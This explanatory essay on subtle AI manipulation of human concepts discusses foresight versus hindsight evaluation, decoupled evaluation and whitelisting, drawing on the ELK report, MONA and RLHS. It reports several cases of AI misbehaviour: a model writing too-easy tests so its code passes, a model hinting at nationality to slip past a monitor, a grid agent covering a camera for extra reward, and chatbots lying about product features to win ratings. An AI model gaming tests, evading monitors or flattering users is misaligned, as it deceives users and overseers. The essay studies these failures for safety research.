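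AI models can influence people who never use them, through text that others write with AI help. In five studies with 2,939 writers, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examined how this help changes readers' impressions of a writer's political views. If people judge what their neighbours think from AI-assisted texts, they may see agreement that came partly from the assistant.

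### Whether any order of lessons is neutral

Even an AI that doesn't favor any concept has to teach something first, and that choice could affect which concept people adopt. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) propose that people use early insights as building blocks for understanding what comes next, so the same evidence in a different order can leave them with a different concept. Four experiments with 570 people supported this account. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* also reports that when two groups of 50 people saw the same trials in different orders, one group relied more than the other on working out answers from the examples in front of them.

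Whoever chooses the lessons can influence which definition people adopt, even if the order is randomized to be fair. Suppose the course on brain tissue has three lessons. One describes a single operation, another explains how a healthy brain renews its proteins, and a third compares a patient's first day with her last. Suppose too that people adopt the overall definition only if the comparison comes first, and otherwise adopt the step-by-step definition. In a random order, the comparison comes first a third of the time, so two-thirds of people adopt the step-by-step definition. If the AI adds another true lesson about single operations, the comparison comes first only a quarter of the time, and three-quarters of people adopt the step-by-step definition.

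If people choose the order of their lessons, they will probably start with whatever has the most inviting title. If they see everything at once, the order depends on where they happen to look. Every order may have some influence on what people conclude. A weaker standard than neutrality is still worth having: nobody should choose the lessons or their order *because* of the answer they lead to.

Human teachers meet this standard fairly well. They constantly influence their pupils' concepts, but a biology teacher gains nothing if her class defines "alive" one way rather than another, and the pupils will have other teachers who explain it differently. A textbook can give a whole country the same lessons in the same order. It also stays the same for years, and critics can read everything the pupils read in it.

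Advertising is a closer comparison. In the 1920s, the makers of Listerine, an antiseptic, ran advertisements that turned "halitosis", then an obscure medical term, into a common name for bad breath. People who had thought of bad breath as a minor embarrassment came to see it as a condition, for which the company sold a treatment. Many of the advertisements' claims about bad breath were true, but they still changed what people counted as a problem and therefore as a solution. However, everyone knew that advertisements were meant to sell something, and rivals could run their own.

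The hospital's AI has as much to gain from the concepts its patients adopt as Listerine's makers had from those of their customers, yet patients come to it as they would to a teacher. It can give every patient a different course, so critics have no common course to examine. It can also track which lessons preceded the best ratings and adjust the next course within days, whereas an advertiser in the 1920s had to wait for sales figures.

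## Keeping human learning free of unwanted AI influence

Families could ask the hospital's AI whether its course on artificial brain tissue was pushing them towards one definition of "the same person". But narrow elicitation doesn't guarantee an answer, because all teaching changes what people think, which leaves many borderline cases of "pushing".

*Subtle manipulation* is influence that changes what people conclude without anything they would recognise as wrong. Christiano and colleagues give the everyday example of someone cleverly talking a person into a position she wouldn't really endorse. They also imagine a virus that has few effects she could notice at first but eventually transforms her values.

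An honest reporter can miss such influences for the same reason it could ignore the machine that nudged Bob into saying "seven", which is that they contradict no detailed explanation people have. Suppose the AI times the pauses in a lesson so that viewers will later find one definition more natural, and nobody understands how this works. The timing looks random to viewers, and the reporter may attribute its effect to chance, because it doesn't distinguish noise from a plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

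A more ambitious reporter might tell people whether something they wouldn't approve of had influenced a decision, but Christiano and colleagues thought methods like theirs probably couldn't produce one. Their plan relies on the rarity of subtle manipulation instead of asking the AI about it. Very few of the things that could happen to a person would quietly make her devoted to paperclips, so if one of them does happen, somebody probably chose it carefully.

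### Judging before or after

The AI researcher Jonathan Uesato, commenting on the ELK report, argued that much of its proposal's protection against subtle manipulation comes from when people judge outcomes. In *foresight evaluation*, people judge a predicted outcome before it has happened or affected them. In *hindsight evaluation*, they judge an outcome after it has happened and affected them.

Suppose the AI predicts that quick operations will preserve 61 per cent of a patient's memories, character and attachments, and that her family will be delighted. People who see this prediction beforehand can object to the 61 per cent. If the hospital instead asks the family afterwards, it will learn only that they are delighted. An AI that learns from the family's answers has an incentive to make families easy to please. Honest answers to plain questions won't reveal the problem, because the family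 is in fact alive, well and happy.

Uesato warned that judgements people make in advance can still end up relying on hindsight. A predicted world may contain technologies, ideologies and customs that today's evaluators can't understand. They may then rank such worlds by how happy the inhabitants seem, which makes the judgement depend on people the AI may have manipulated. The same thing happens if evaluators mainly see favourable reports by future people, or footage of people writing them, instead of footage of how they live.

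ARC feared an outcome it privately called "flourishing-prime", a future that is very hard to distinguish from one in which people flourish. Christiano accepted that realistic futures would be far too complicated for people in 2022 to judge. But he didn't think foresight evaluation had to be difficult, because in the delegation chain people judge only the next short step, much as they already decide what to do tomorrow. As long as AI defends them, their reasoning doesn't have to improve as fast as the AI does. Uesato put more weight on strengthening the evaluators, for example by having AIs debate in front of them. He thought this had a good chance of keeping up with AI for a long time, though not indefinitely.

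In staged learning, people take the course first and then judge the operations in foresight. They judge the course itself in hindsight, when it may already have changed what they count as success. Somebody who hasn't taken the course would therefore have to judge it too, using a prediction of how it affects people. For example, an outsider could object to the prediction that "families who take this course mostly come to approve of operations that leave 61 per cent".

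### Rewarding lessons separately from results

Developers can also build foresight into an AI's training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of doing this at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns from rewards, and each action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA removes that credit and replaces it with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

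ordinary training: reward now + later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval, given without seeing the results

One experiment closely resembles the hospital's course. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The tests were like a course in which every sentence is true but nobody compares the first day with the last. With MONA, the model got no credit for writing easy tests when its code later passed them. Its code earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

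In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

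The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model decide on each loan and based their approval of the rewriting on how well that decision turned out. After this change, the hints came back. This is a small experimental version of Uesato's worry, since the approval still came before the model's own decision but depended on an outcome that the model could influence.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that relying on expert forecasters could cause a similar failure. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden hints and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the overseer would object to how the model earned it. At the hospital, asking experts whether families will approve would reward a manipulative course, so the experts would have to answer whether families should want it instead.

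The method can work even when approval is not very accurate. The researchers also used a simple grid game where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in, but the agent can cover the camera with one block and then push both in for extra reward. An agent that planned far ahead learned to do this, while one trained with MONA did not. When the researchers added a lot of random error to the approval, they could still find a planning length at which the agent did the job without cheating, though that length sometimes had to be longer than MONA's single step.

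MONA removes the reward for setting up a later success, but the AI can still gain by misleading whoever approves its current step. If the hospital's AI can persuade a reviewer that a one-sided course is balanced, it will earn approval for that course. The method also gives up good plans that people can't foresee. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that an AI trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible. They did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could probably still detect and correct.

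### When hindsight works better

In the same month, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported results in *RLHS* that seem to favour hindsight. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers on products whose features the shoppers couldn't see. When trained on ratings that a simulated shopper gave straight after the conversation, the chatbots learned to make products sound better than they were. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K screen resolution the customer wanted.

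The alternative was to simulate what happened after the purchase and collect the rating then. The simulation did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot couldn't improve its rating by raising false hopes. The researchers compared the two kinds of chatbot in a study with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
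| Satisfaction once buyers knew what they had bought (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering a customer is misbehaviour within a single step, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They would keep foresight and add other methods of catching such misbehaviour, because using hindsight brings back the AI's incentive to plan several steps ahead.

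The two results are more compatible than this exchange suggests. A chatbot could change what shoppers believed about a television, but not their standard for what counted as 8K, so seeing the outcome corrected their mistake. The hospital's course changes the standard itself, so judging the outcome by the new standard corrects nothing. The immediate ratings were also only partly foresight in the relevant sense, because shoppers gave them before the outcome but after the chatbot had influenced them.

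This suggests using foresight to set the standard and hindsight to check the facts. Before anyone takes the course, the family could write down the plain questions they care about, such as whether the woman remembers her wedding, and check the answers after the operations. But a written standard can preserve a mistake. People who believed in miasma would have asked for cleaner air, and a doctor who had just learned about viruses would have had to go against their request.

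### Letting people in one future judge another

Christiano and colleagues worry that an AI meant to gather resources for people might find it easier to manipulate them into being satisfied. They propose *decoupled evaluation*, in which people in one possible future judge a different one. The judges don't live in the future they judge, so an AI can't improve that future's score by changing the people in it.

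Suppose the hospital is choosing between a future with quick operations and one with careful operations. In the quick future, the AI teaches families the step-by-step definition, and 90 per cent of them approve of what happened. In the careful future, families learn the overall definition. The AI predicts that only 20 per cent of those families would approve of the quick future if they heard an honest description of it. Decoupled evaluation therefore gives the quick plan a score of 20 instead of 90, and the AI gains nothing from its one-sided course.

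This works only if the judges have had different lessons. If the AI would teach the same course in both futures, 90 per cent of the judges would approve of the quick operations too.

The judges also have to understand a world they don't live in. Uesato thought this would be about as hard for them as judging the future is for people today. Christiano agreed that the two tasks are very similar, but expected future judges to have learned a great deal, including, he hoped, everything an AI from 2022 knew. Even well-informed judges may have different values from everyone in the world they are judging. If they dislike that world, it could be because an AI manipulated its inhabitants, or because the inhabitants have learned something from living there.

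### A thousand advertisements

Manipulation is hardest to catch when every step looks normal. In an example by Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, after careful thought, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over her reasoning without finding anything wrong. An AI that went by her final opinion would help her make paperclips.

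Before watching, she didn't care which advertisement she saw. Christiano and colleagues propose considering all the people she might have become, in futures that looked equally good to her beforehand, and averaging their opinions. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the approval that each of these *n* possible people would give an outcome, its score is:

(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose that there are 1,000 such advertisements and only one would make her a convert. The convert approves of a world full of paperclips at 100 per cent, and the other 999 possible people at 0 per cent. The average is:

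(1 × 100% + 999 × 0%) / 1,000 = 0.1%

The actual viewer approves completely, but comparing her opinion with the average shows that it is highly unusual. We can tell this without knowing how the advertisement works, or even that it caused her opinion.

The result depends on which futures go into the average. If people's own AI considers only its own possible actions, the marketer's advertisement may appear in every future. All 1,000 possible viewers are then converts, and the average is 100 per cent. The average therefore has to include advertisements that the marketer could have run but didn't, and the AI has to report what each would have led to. Christiano and colleagues are not sure that people can get reliable answers to such questions, even from an honest AI. An AI less capable than the marketer might not be able to work out the other advertisements. It would then have to estimate in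 general terms how much a skilled marketer could influence people.

Averaging also fails if most of the available courses lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the hospital's AI could teach 1,000 courses, each of which leads every family that takes it to one of the two definitions. As before, 90 per cent of families approve of quick operations under the step-by-step definition and 20 per cent under the overall one, while 70 per cent approve of careful operations under either.

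| Courses that lead to the step-by-step definition | Average approval of quick operations | Plan with the higher approval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 55% | Careful |
| 900 of 1,000 | 83% | Quick |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 90% | Quick |

Averaging can remove the effect of choosing an unusual course, but not a bias that most of the courses share. In the first row, an AI that picked a course for its effect could get 90 per cent approval from the families who took it, and the average would show that this was unusual. In the other rows, no course stands out. This could happen without anyone planning it, for instance if every course came from a model that usually described one operation at a time.

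### When the unusual case is the right one

Christiano and colleagues found that a slight change in the air, which slowly leads people's judgement astray, is a counterexample to their own proposal. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 possible atmospheres, and only one of them, ordinary air, keeps people sane. If everyone in the other 999 comes to love paperclips, average approval of a world full of paperclips is 99.9 per cent, and the sane judgement looks like the outlier.

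As with the advertisement, one possible person disagrees with 999 others, but the lesson is the opposite. The average doesn't show whether she is the only one an adversary has manipulated or the only one who can still think clearly.

Christiano and colleagues would therefore treat the average as a presumption that people could set aside when one situation is much closer than the others to the conditions humans are adapted to, as ordinary air is. They would not give the default this privilege, because an adversary may have arranged it. For example, the marketer's advertisement was what the viewer would have seen if nobody had interfered.

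This exception covers the atmosphere, but learning itself raises a similar problem. Suppose people who believe in miasma could take any of 1,000 courses on disease, only one of which includes a look through a microscope. The possible pupil who takes that course rejects miasma, while the other 999 keep believing in it. Averaging their views would dismiss the only pupil who had learned something important. The exception wouldn't prevent this, because looking through a microscope isn't especially close to the conditions humans are adapted to.

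The pupil can take other people to the microscope and let them see for themselves, whereas the paperclip convert, whose opinion came from the rhythm of an advertisement, has no comparable evidence to offer. People could therefore treat an unusual opinion as a reason to investigate rather than to reject it. Investigating wouldn't help much if the convert had a powerful AI to argue her case, because the AI's skill, rather than the evidence, might persuade listeners. It also works better for discoveries than for decisions, since looking through a microscope can't settle which definition of "the same person" to adopt.

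### Choosing influences in advance

In his reply to Uesato, Christiano suggested something like a *whitelist*, which permits only what is on it. People would use foresight to decide what they *want* to influence them. He didn't expect them to inspect each of an AI's actions for signs of manipulation.

Before learning about the new brain tissue, a family might list what they want to draw on: conversations with relatives, the advice of two surgeons who disagree, and the records of earlier patients. The marketer's advertisement isn't on the list, so they would never see it, and they wouldn't need to know how it would have affected them. Like staged learning, the list has the useful default of keeping out whatever people haven't deliberately let in.

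Christiano credited Wei Dai with the objection that people form their views largely through social processes in which they compete with one another, so it may be hard to separate the social influences people want from manipulation that AI advisers make possible. For example, a sister on the family's list might sincerely repeat arguments that her own AI had selected to win her over, and the family would have good reasons to listen to her.

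Removing the sister from the list would also have drawbacks. In an essay on separating deliberation from competition, Christiano describes two people, Alice and Bob, who talk to learn from each other and settle their differences. Each also has a motive to influence the other by leaving things out or playing on fears. He thinks contact with other people helps them stay sane, and he doesn't offer a clean way to keep the good influence without the bad. A commenter worried that persuasion could become so powerful that Alice couldn't tell whether Bob, or an AI acting for him, was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trusted one another could then still think together, but outsiders wouldn't dare to believe what the groups had learned.

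People also can't list an influence they have never heard of. Believers in miasma would probably have listed respected doctors, who shared their belief, and left out the microscope. They could revise the list as they learned, but the people making each revision would have learned from the influences on the previous list. The family could reduce this problem by reserving a place on the list for someone who disagrees with everyone else on it.

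### Changing conditions slowly

In the atmosphere example, nobody is trying to derange people, so the remedy can't depend on finding an adversary. Christiano and colleagues suggest that AI could keep people in familiar conditions and, when something has to change, look for the new conditions that most resemble the old ones. It could also shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to introduce changes slowly. AI could be wary of a different atmosphere without knowing why it deranges people.

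When changes are made slowly, people can trace a harm to the change that caused it, as long as the harm appears before the next change. Suppose a new kind of air, food or AI companion takes five years to affect people's judgement. If a town makes one such change every year, it will have made several more by the time anyone notices the first effects, and people won't know which one to reverse. If it waits six years between changes, only one change could have caused each new effect. Ten changes would then take about sixty years instead of ten. Towns could save time by each trying a different change and comparing the results, as long as the changes didn't spread from one town to another.

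This remedy shares a weakness with the step-by-step definition. People who compare each year only with the one before may accept a long series of small losses. To notice a slow decline, they need a record from the beginning. They could write down their reasons for important judgements, give people the same cases to judge every ten years and look for changes that nobody can explain.

Slow change is much less useful against an adversary. A manipulative ten-second advertisement can look familiar and leave the viewer's surroundings unchanged. A patient marketer could also spread the manipulation over decades. Slowness would at least give defenders more time to respond, but competitors who didn't accept the same limits would gain an advantage.

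### Learning in separate groups

Comparing groups can reveal influence that people inside each group can't see, just as films of patients revealed that American and British psychiatrists diagnosed differently. To check an AI's lessons, people could learn in separate groups, some with that AI, some with a different one and some without AI. If they studied artificial brain tissue this way, for example, researchers could record the percentage of each group that adopts the step-by-step definition.

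| Taught by AI A | Taught by AI B | Taught without AI | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 50 | AI A's lessons favour this definition |
| 80 | 80 | 50 | Both AIs favour it, or both taught a fact that the third group missed |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | The facts favour it, or the same influence reached everyone |

Using several AIs protects people from a quirk of one model, but not from quirks the models share. Two companies may train their models on much the same text and reward them for the same kinds of answers, and both models could then produce the second row. Only a comparison with the group without AI would reveal the difference, and even that would not detect an influence that had already reached the group's teachers and textbooks.

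Comparing people who learn with AI to people who learn without it doesn't by itself show which group is right. Go players in the Korean army happened to be without AI, and their slower progress was a reason to learn from the programs. In Go, everyone could tell improvement from mere change by seeing who won. But for the concept of "the same person", a difference between the groups shows only that people had a choice. Knowing this is still useful, because people can then discuss a choice that learning from AI might otherwise have settled for them.

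Researchers would also need many groups. If members talk to one another and settle on a shared view, a group of a hundred people may provide little more evidence than a single person. With only one group per AI, differences between the groups could be due to chance, so researchers would need perhaps ten groups for each AI, with no contact between groups until they had recorded their conclusions.

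Christiano's essay considered a more drastic version, in which Alice and Bob split up and think separately, possibly for a very long time. They could still trade, but couldn't really learn from each other. Coming back together might be difficult, because either could have decided in the meantime to treat the other as an opponent. Separation also removes a check on bad thinking, because a community with dysfunctional ways of settling factual questions would normally lose influence to communities that make fewer mistakes. If it were protected from them, it might never have to correct itself.

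How much this matters depends on how often groups go wrong when left alone. One participant in the discussion under *decoupling deliberation from competition* contrasts a rosy view, in which a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, with a pessimistic one, in which almost everybody goes wrong. On the most pessimistic version, people would have to keep splitting into groups and selecting among them to make progress. The participant sees little empirical support for the idea that permanent backsliding would be widespread. If most groups stay on course, the odd one out is worth investigating, but if most go wrong in different ways, comparing them will show only that they disagree, not whom to believe. Letting competition pick the winner wouldn't solve this, since groups can also win by being better at fighting or persuading.

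The group without AI would be the hardest to maintain. Its members would learn more slowly, and in some domains they might be unable to learn at all without AI to explain what it had found. They would also have to give up tools that everyone around them was using. But such a group would be hard to create once everybody has grown up with AI teachers, so people would have to set it up before they knew which questions it would need to answer.
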